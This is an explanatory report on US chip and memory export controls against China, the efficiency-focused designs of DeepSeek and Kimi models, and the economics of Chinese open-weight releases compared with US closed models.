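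The main dispute with Japan was over CXMT, which BIS left off the Entity List even though it was the most obvious candidate. CXMT was expanding from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, which made it a very large customer for equipment makers. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. CSIS cites an unconfirmed press report that Japan argued forcefully against the listing, and considers it possible that Japan threatened to keep approving sales to CXMT even if the United States listed it. In that case, the listing would have hurt US equipment makers without doing much to stop CXMT. AI Frontiers adds that Japanese law gives the government less power than the United States has to restrict exports to a particular foreign company.

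South Korea received no exemption. Its equipment makers came fully under the new US rules, and Samsung lost its Chinese HBM sales. US officials told CSIS that the prospect of a future exemption was meant to encourage Seoul to adopt its own controls, as Japan and the Netherlands had done. CSIS thinks South Korea may prefer to remain subject to US law, because China might be less likely to retaliate against restrictions that Seoul did not choose.

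### The arguments over tighter rules

Supporters of tighter rules argue that memory is now what limits China's production of AI chips. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that China would make at most about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 without foreign HBM, but could make more than 5 million with an unlimited supply. The second number is an upper bound, since it assumes all of China's most advanced processor capacity goes into Ascend chips. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks are better evidence. According to the same study, Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or access to Taiwan's chip factories.

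AI Frontiers proposes putting CXMT on the Entity List, controlling hybrid bonding tools and pressing the Netherlands to stop servicing the ASML machines already in China. If Japan refuses to cooperate, BIS could withdraw Japan's exemption as a last resort. The article also recommends introducing new rules with as little notice as possible, even if some allies have not yet agreed to them. To curb smuggling, it recommends warning packaging companies about suspicious orders, paying whistleblowers and raising BIS's budget by 60% to $303 million. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. CSIS notes that the agency's largest administrative penalty ever was $300 million, while the Chinese AI chip market is worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

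Some of these measures would conflict. Short notice prevents stockpiling, but the United States needs time to persuade the Japanese and Dutch governments, and without their cooperation Chinese factories can buy many of the same machines elsewhere. CSIS, which favours strict controls, concludes that a simple rule issued quickly does more than a carefully designed one issued late. The sale of 7 million stacks in December 2024 supports that view for memory, since BIS could have restricted Samsung's exports without waiting for another country to pass a law. It is less relevant to equipment, where BIS had chosen to leave much of the control to allies.

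A ban also creates a market for Chinese memory. Wang attributes China's lag in HBM more to a lack of investment than to export controls. Demand was so low until recently that even Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019. Once Huawei could no longer rely on South Korea for HBM, Chinese memory makers had a large domestic customer and more reason to expect government support. Wang still expects the controls to make China's progress slower and more expensive. The Next Platform thinks they will give the United States and its allies only a little extra time.

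The commercial objection has weakened for memory companies, because by late 2025 they were moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM to meet demand from the AI industry. It is as strong as before for equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron.

China can also retaliate. A week after the December rule, it announced an anti-monopoly investigation of Nvidia, and it later restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States. In November 2025, as part of trade talks with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. AI Frontiers attributes BIS's shelving of a plan to list CXMT, reported in May 2025, to similar concerns. The Trump administration also weakened the memory ban when it later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, which come with HBM that China could not legally buy separately.

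## 2024 to 2026: Chinese models that need less memory and computation

A company that cannot buy enough chips or memory can try to build models that need less of both. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, has done this since at least May 2024, when it released DeepSeek-V2. It publishes its designs in unusual detail. Some of its methods reduce memory use, others reduce computation, and others reduce the data sent between chips. US rules restricted these resources at different times and to different degrees, so the details of DeepSeek's designs show how far the controls can explain its choices.

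### Latent attention

The attention step of a model has many "heads", each of which compares the current token with earlier ones in a different way. In the original design, every head has its own key and value for every token, and the KV cache stores them all. Developers outside China had already reduced the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 128 heads per layer but stores eight sets of keys and values.

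DeepSeek compresses the keys and values instead. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method, multi-head latent attention, which V2 already used. All heads compute their keys and values from the same list of numbers, the model's internal representation of the token. The model first multiplies this list by a matrix that makes it much shorter:

compressed vector = shrinking matrix × token's representation

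The cache holds only this vector and a short extra key that records the token's position. Two other matrices can recover the keys and values of every head:

keys = key matrix × compressed vector

values = value matrix × compressed vector

The model learns all three matrices in training, so it learns which information to keep. In V3, the compressed vector has 512 numbers per layer and the position key has 64, for a total of 576. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so the usual formula gives 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give the same two figures.

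For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache is therefore 9 GB and Llama's is 66 GB. An H800 would need about 3 milliseconds to read V3's cache for each new token and 20 to read Llama's. Compression accounts for only part of the difference, since Llama also has twice as many layers. Per layer, V3's cache is 3.6 times smaller than Llama's.

DeepSeek reports that quality stays comparable to that of standard attention, but the method requires more arithmetic. When V3 generates text, its 128 heads all work on the same compressed vector, so it performs about 240 operations for every byte of cache. The H800 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it can just keep up. The H20 can do only 37. Latent attention therefore suits a chip with plenty of computing power much better than it suits the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after October 2023.

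### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits the largest part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers, V3 has 256 such experts and one more that every token uses. The router scores the 256 and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

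This saves a lot of training computation. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token for V3, 394 billion for Qwen2.5 72B (a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba), and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

Routers tend to send more tokens to some experts than to others, which overloads the chips that hold the busy experts while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead mostly adjusts each expert's score, lowering it slightly when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when the expert gets too few. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

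A mixture of experts still needs enough memory to hold every expert, because the next token may need any of them. It reads fewer weights per token, but this saving shrinks when a provider serves many users. If 100 users' tokens went to experts at random, about 96% of the experts in a layer would receive at least one, and the chips would have to read nearly all the weights. Providers therefore spread the experts over many chips and collect enough tokens for each expert. Every token then has to travel between chips in every layer, and the links between them can limit speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user over ordinary 50 GB/s network cards, and about 1,200 over the 900 GB/s links of a newer Nvidia system, though they have not tested the second figure. Mixture of experts thus made DeepSeek more dependent on the links between chips,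 which Nvidia had slowed down in the H800.

Another addition, a small module that guesses the token after next, lets the model generate more text in each pass. The main model checks the guess during its next step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of the guesses are right, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Numbers with 8 bits take up half the space, and the H800 can multiply them twice as fast, but 8 bits can represent only 256 values. Software normally rescales a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits. If that number is far larger than the rest, the rescaling pushes the small ones towards zero, and the model loses the information in them.

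DeepSeek limits the resulting errors by rescaling numbers in small groups, using groups of 128 for intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for weights. It also had to work around a weakness of the H800 chip, which keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up many 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the total to more precise arithmetic units after every 128 products. The most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, stay at higher precision.

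To measure any drop in quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both formats on roughly a trillion tokens. The training error differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs. It did not repeat the comparison at V3's full size because it would have had to pay for a second complete training run.

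### Hiding the slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, eight to a server. In practice, a chip could send about 160 GB/s to others in its server and at most 50 GB/s to chips in other servers. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts across eight servers, and without countermeasures the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging tokens as calculating.

DeepSeek restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The network carries one copy of the token to each server, and faster links inside the server pass it to the chips that hold the chosen experts. This can halve the network traffic, but the router can't always choose the eight experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek also trained without splitting individual matrices across several chips, a common technique that needs fast links.

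The chips exchange the remaining data while they calculate. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. A schedule called DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so a chip can calculate for one batch while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek reports that nearly all the communication between experts overlaps with calculation in this way. However, the chips must store two copies of the parameters, and up to 20 of each H800's processing units handle communication instead of calculating. Later researchers found a way to do without the second copy, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

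### The $5.6 million figure

The V3 report gives the cost of training as $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including instruction-following | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
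| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, the main stage took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 386 trillion per second for each chip. That is 39% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and about 20% of its peak with 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips or implausibly high efficiency.

But the figure covers only the final run and, as DeepSeek states, leaves out earlier research and experiments. Those included the 8-bit tests, which needed two runs of the 230-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. At V3's pace, one such run would have cost very roughly $200,000. The last stage looks cheap partly because DeepSeek trained V3 to reason using the outputs of another of its models, from the R1 series, whose own training is not in the total. The total also excludes salaries, data and failed ideas.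 DeepSeek ran V3 on its own cluster, so it had to pay for 2,048 chips up front, regardless of their rental price.

The $5.6 million figure is still useful for comparing final training runs. Training a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on as many tokens as V3, using the same chips at the same speed, would have cost about $52 million, so V3's design cut the cost roughly tenfold. Comparing $5.6 million with a US company's whole research budget would make the saving look much larger than it was.

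### DeepSeek-V3.2: reading part of the cache

Latent attention makes each token's entry in the cache smaller, but the model still reads every entry. DeepSeek changed this in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component, the "lightning indexer", scores every earlier token by its relevance to the current one. The main attention step then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token text.

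DeepSeek was able to adapt the last version of V3.1 instead of training a new model from scratch. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the full attention step would focus on. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

The work in the main attention step is now proportional to the text's length times 2,048, instead of the square of the length. The model needs no less memory, because any earlier token may become relevant again and so has to stay in the cache. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the length, although each comparison takes little computation. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that this becomes a significant part of the total work in long texts, and suggests letting several layers share one selection of tokens.

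DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality in V3.2 compared with V3.1. Users in blind comparisons rated the two about equally, and V3.2 scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts. V3.2 had some advantage because it was trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which could have made up for a small loss from the sparse attention.

V3.2 also tended to use more tokens than its US competitors to reach an answer. On programming contest problems it used an average of about 42,000 tokens, compared with 22,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and got a lower rating. A variant that DeepSeek allowed to reason for longer matched Gemini's rating with 77,000 tokens. The extra tokens can cancel out the savings from a lower price per token.

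### DeepSeek-V4: a million tokens in 5 GB

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro can handle texts of a million tokens, about eight times V3.2's limit.

V4's layers alternate between two ways of merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. "Compressed sparse attention" combines every four tokens into one entry, then uses an indexer like V3.2's to choose which entries to read. At a million tokens, each of these layers in V4-Pro stores 250,000 entries and reads 1,024. "Heavily compressed attention" combines every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800, few enough to read them all. Both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

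DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters. The cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a common older design that stores eight sets of 16-bit keys and values per layer. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, that design would need 250 GB for a million tokens, so V4-Pro needs about 5 GB. V3 needed almost twice as much as V4-Pro for a text one-eighth as long.

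V4 also stores its experts' weights in 4 bits, and the model gets extra training to adapt to the rounding. The weights need half the memory they would in 8 bits. This doesn't speed up the arithmetic on current chips, which multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek also divided the experts' work into waves, so that a chip can calculate with one group of experts while tokens for the next group arrive. According to the report, 1 GB/s of link speed is then enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip working at the pace of V3's training would need 63 GB/s, and an H20 running at its full 8-bit speed would need 48 GB/s. In DeepSeek's tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, ordinary inference tasks ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with this method as with well-tuned software that lacked it.

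Compression does reduce quality. V4's ability to find specific passages is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declines beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on a retrieval test designed by OpenAI, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 92.9. Training was also less stable than V3's, with repeated jumps in the training error. DeepSeek found two fixes that worked but says it doesn't fully understand why. It calls the architecture "relatively complex" and wants to simplify it.

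With these changes combined, the smaller version, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V3.2, and took roughly a quarter less computation to train than V3. Before the final training stages, it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, though not on some tests of coding and mathematics. Its training text, which was better than V3's and more than twice as long, also contributed to these results. Factual knowledge seems to depend more on size. On one test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 30 and the larger V4-Pro scored 55.

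### Kimi K3: a record of fixed size

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In most of the model's layers, the stored record stays the same size however long the text is.

These layers use "linear" attention. They keep a single table of numbers that links keys to values, instead of an entry for every token. For each new token, the layer looks up the value that the table currently returns for the token's key, then corrects the table by part of the difference between that value and the token's actual value. It also lets old contents fade, at different rates in different parts of the table. The table stays the same size, so reading it takes as much computation after a million tokens as after a thousand.

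A table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text. K3 therefore combines 69 layers that use such a table with 24 that use latent attention over the whole text, according to SemiAnalysis. Only those 24 need a cache that grows with the text, so the cache is 74% smaller than if all 93 layers had one. If each of the 24 stores as much per token as a layer of V3 did, the cache for a million tokens would take up about 28 GB, more than five times as much as in V4-Pro. But K3 can look up any single token in those layers, whereas V4 merges tokens into groups.

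Moonshot first presented this kind of attention in *Kimi Linear*, which reports that it outperformed full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The comparison used a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works in a model with 2.8 trillion.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Active per token | Share active |
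|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. In its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot claims that the model has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, which roughly means that K3 could reach the same quality with 40% of the training computation. Moonshot attributes the gain to the new attention, the sparser experts and better training data together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

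Moonshot used the gain to build a bigger model rather than a cheaper one. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as its predecessor, described in *Kimi K2* (2025). hfviewer, a site that maps model designs, lists K3's weights as 4-bit, but even at that precision they take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 H100s. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that K3, unlike R1, was not a discount substitute for US models. The extra size did improve quality. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, cites an independent index on which K3 scored 57.1 and the leading US model 59.9.

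### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Many commentators think the export controls helped make DeepSeek's models cheap by forcing engineers who couldn't buy the best chips to use the ones they had more efficiently. The best evidence for this comes from Zhao and colleagues, who include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They write that the H800's links are slower "for regulatory compliance" and present several features of V3 as responses to the slower links, including the DualPipe schedule and the limit of four servers per token. They also say that DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

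Even here, the controls are only part of the explanation. V3's slowest links were the 50 GB/s network cards between servers, and Nvidia's H100 servers use cards of the same speed. Sending one copy to each server and forwarding it internally would also help on H100s, perhaps more, because their internal links are faster. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4. Without the controls, DeepSeek would probably have put less work into communication, but any company training a large mixture-of-experts model would have needed to do some.

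The argument is weaker for methods that save memory. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024, seven months before the US banned exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Earlier rules had restricted chips' computing speed and the links between chips, but not memory. A laboratory designing for the H20 would therefore have tried to reduce computation, but latent attention increases it.

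Scarcity could still have contributed. A company with too few chips also has too little total memory, and a smaller cache lets each chip serve more users. DeepSeek built V2 after the United States had also banned the H800, when it could expect its chip supply to stay limited. V2 came too early for the HBM ban to have caused latent attention, but DeepSeek might have developed it later if it had had unlimited chips.

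V3.2, V4 and K3 all came after the HBM ban, so the ban could have prompted their designs. In its reports, however, DeepSeek attributes its new attention designs to the need to process very long texts, as models reason for longer and work through tasks as agents. US companies have the same need, and the computation required for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length on any chip.

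US companies also had commercial reasons to cut costs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Several of DeepSeek's methods build on American work. Google researchers proposed sharing keys and values between attention heads in 2019, one of the two fixes for V4's unstable training follows an OpenAI model, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3. Zhao and colleagues claim only that V3 was the first large open model trained in 8 bits. Closed laboratories rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can study Chinese methods in detail but have to guess at many American ones. This may make the two countries' methods look more different than they are.

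DeepSeek blamed V3.2's narrower knowledge on "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less training computation, and planned to increase it. V4-Pro then used about three times as much training computation as V3. Together with the growth from K2 to K3, this suggests that Chinese laboratories always wanted more computing power and became efficient partly to make up for the lack of it. This pattern is consistent with scarcity having an effect, but any company that saw larger models perform better would also want more computing power.

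A shortage of chips can also slow the search for efficient methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that testing every technique on a full-sized model would have been too expensive, so they tried each one on small models and combined them in a single large run. A company with more chips can test more techniques at full scale and find out sooner which ones fail.

A laboratory with more chips can also gain more from the same method. If a method halves the computation a model needs, a laboratory with 2,000 chips can do the work of 4,000, and one with 100,000 can do the work of 200,000. The larger laboratory can still do 50 times as much work, and because DeepSeek publishes its methods, the larger laboratory can adopt this one by reading the report and adapting its software. Efficiency helps the smaller laboratory catch up only if its rival does not adopt the method, or if the task has a fixed size.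 Serving a conversation of a million tokens is a task of fixed size, and a company without enough memory for a 250 GB cache may well have enough for a 5 GB one.

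## From January 2025: Chinese labs release weights while US labs sell access

Until 2025, people who wanted to run a strong language model on their own machines usually chose an American one. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that researchers in both countries based their experiments on later Llama models while those models led the field. Lambert, who builds open models at the US institute Ai2, wrote in February 2026 that all the open models that had drawn attention in the past year were Chinese. Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, had replaced Llama as the default for research.

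### How the lead changed hands

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek started from V3, had it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI already sold access to a reasoning model, o1, but kept the weights private and hid most of the working from customers. R1 did about as well as o1 on the usual tests, and its licence let anyone download it, alter it and sell access to it. A week later DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's share price fell 17% in one day.

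Investors apparently feared that companies would need fewer chips if good models were so cheap to make. Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that large-scale training gives a company no lasting advantage. The argument relies partly on a reported training cost of under $6 million for R1, but that figure is for V3's final training run and excludes R1's own training.

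Alibaba was already publishing weights on a large scale before R1 drew attention to China's open models. In 2024 its Qwen 2.5 family alone included over 100 downloadable models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that Moonshot and Z.ai, another Beijing start-up, moved from a mixture of open and closed models towards open release. Downloads shifted more slowly, with Qwen overtaking Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to a Stanford analysis cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

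### Selling access

A company that sells access to a closed model pays for training before it has any customers. Each token the model then generates adds a small cost in chips and electricity. The company charges more than this running cost and hopes the difference will eventually pay for the training and the next model. If it published the weights, a competitor that hadn't paid for training could run the same model and charge only slightly more than the running cost.

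OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions to people and companies and charge developers by the token. OpenAI has also shown advertisements in its chatbot since February 2026. In *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, Landymore (2026) reports that the company expected the advertisements to bring in $1 billion a year and that business customers now provide most of its revenue.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By this measure, it spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

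Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, cites the company's stock-market filing, which shows revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

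The comparison makes Anthropic's revenue look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI's because, as Dina notes, Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales.

Both companies depend on further growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. At October's rate of revenue, it would take in only about $340 billion by then, and it has other costs to cover. Investors have so far been willing to bet on the growth. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

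These figures don't fit Grogan's March 2026 claim that models had become a commodity. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year when customers could download strong models for free. Prices are under some pressure, though. Anthropic reported in its filing that price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that Anthropic may have been responding to competitors' price cuts. OpenAI was one of those competitors, so this is only weak evidence that Chinese models are forcing US prices down.

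### Free weights and paid hosting

Chinese labs that publish their weights also sell access. They run their models on their own servers and charge by subscription or by the token, as US companies do. Many customers pay because a trillion-parameter model is expensive and difficult to run themselves, but they can switch to another host if the developer's price is too high.

So far, releasing weights has brought in much less money than selling access. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on Moonshot's application to list in Hong Kong, collects revenue figures for four companies. The Chinese companies' valuations in the table come from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), and the US companies' valuations come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

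| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion, July to September | $81 billion (October) | $1.4 trillion, target for its listing |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, July to September | about $50 billion (September) | $1.25 trillion, funding round |
| Z.ai | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion (August) | $66 billion, stock market |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | over $800 million (August) | – |
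| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | – | about $74 billion |
| Moonshot | – | $300 million (June) | $50 billion, funding round |

*Amounts in yuan converted at LatePost's rate of about 6.7 to the dollar.*

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes less than two days to bring in the equivalent of Moonshot's annualised June revenue. The Chinese companies' annualised figures should also be read with some caution. LatePost points out that ARR, the term they use, can mean either revenue from continuing subscriptions or all recent revenue scaled up to a year, and that Z.ai and MiniMax haven't made clear which they mean. Z.ai's August figure is more than five times the annual rate of its first-half sales. Its sales may have grown sharply over the summer, or one good month may have inflated the estimate.

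Some Chinese labs are backed by other businesses. Alibaba has a large online retail business and rents out computing power, so it can earn money when a customer runs Qwen on its servers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Moonshot has no such parent and depends on investors, including Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned phone company China Mobile.

Low training costs also help. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a survey of possible reasons by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, begins with the simplest one, that the models Chinese labs give away cost far less to make than American models.

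A free release can also attract investors. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese labs focus slightly more on test scores than US labs do, because they need to look close to the frontier to raise money and win users. It predicted in May that these labs would have trouble raising money before their closed US competitors did, perhaps within the year. That had not happened to Moonshot by September. Its valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $20 billion in May and $35 billion in July, and it was then seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion. But Moonshot's revenue was still tiny relative to its valuation, and a high valuation before a listing doesn't show that the business can pay for its next models.

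### The price of one task

For a task that involves reading 40,000 tokens and writing 10,000, the price is

40,000 × input price + 10,000 × output price

When R1 came out, the difference between the two countries' prices was enormous.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input and output | Price of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (list price in January 2025) | closed | $15 and $60 | $1.20 |
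| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | open | $0.55 and $2.19 | $0.04 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | open | $3 and $15 | $0.27 |

OpenAI charged 27 times as much per token as DeepSeek. Moonshot now charges about six times as much for K3 as DeepSeek did for R1, while OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices. K3 is a far stronger model than R1, so its customers get more for their money, but only smaller or older Chinese models can be described as nearly free.

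General comparisons of price still favour the Chinese models. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (July 2026) describes them as having "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. That may be true of Chinese models as a whole, but the study of how financial markets reacted to R1 and K3 concluded that K3 was not a discount substitute for US models.

A price advantage also shrinks if the cheaper model uses more tokens for the same work. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses almost twice as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro on programming problems, so if it were a quarter of the price per token, it would be about half the price per problem.

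### Why a lab short of chips gives its model away

Moonshot presented K3 in mid-July 2026. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had used up its computing capacity. LatePost adds that Moonshot reserved the capacity for existing paying customers. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so that anyone with enough hardware could offer the same model.

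This looks less strange given how little Moonshot had to lose. When a lab releases its weights, some customers move to other hosts. A lab with idle chips loses the profit it would have made from them. But a lab that already has more customers than it can serve can replace those customers from its queue, so the release costs it very little in the short run.

A lab that releases its weights can also benefit from other companies' chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. Those companies run the model for customers whom Moonshot would otherwise have turned away, and who might have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers who write software around K3 may later buy access from Moonshot or choose its next model.

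Moonshot has also tried to earn money from the other hosts. According to China Money Network, it was discussing revenue-sharing agreements that would let Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer Kimi. Tencent Technology reported in August that Moonshot wanted 30%. At K3's list price, Moonshot would earn about 8 cents from the 27-cent task above and would need no chips to do so. Cloud companies have little reason to pay for a model they could legally host for free, so Moonshot presumably had something else to offer, such as technical help or an exemption from conditions in its licence.

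But a chip shortage alone isn't enough to make a company release its weights. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the same quarter and kept its models closed. It could rent more at a high price and earn enough from its customers to pay for it. Moonshot had much less money, and US rules restricted which chips it could buy. A company has more reason to release its weights when it can't fix a shortage by spending more, and the export controls plausibly put Chinese labs in that position. Chan thinks limited computing power makes open release more attractive to these labs but doesn't fully explain why they choose it.

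A lab doesn't need to be short of chips to release its weights either, since Meta had plenty when it released Llama. The argument about customers in a queue weakens as a lab grows. If Moonshot uses the money from its listing to buy capacity, each customer who leaves for another host will cost it more.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the Chinese government's support for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints. Open models help offset a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders say leaves the country about two years behind the United States. They also give Chinese chipmakers a common model to optimise their hardware for. Xi Jinping endorsed open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after K3 appeared, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

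### Did US policy push developers towards open models?

Jin and colleagues looked for a connection by combining six data sources: Chinese policy documents, a database of open model releases, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, papers on the preprint server arXiv, data on which companies the papers' authors worked for, and the full text of US patents and patent applications.

Their main test concerns "forks", copies that developers make of a project on GitHub so that they can change it. They counted weekly forks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each group of projects, they calculated

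change = average forks per project in a given week − average in the week before the event

They did this separately for China and the United States, and for language-model projects and other software. The other software serves as a check, because forks of both kinds of project would have risen if Chinese developers had become more active on GitHub in general.

After the events, weekly forks of the average language-model project rose by 0.143 for China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for the United States, or about one every year and a half. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

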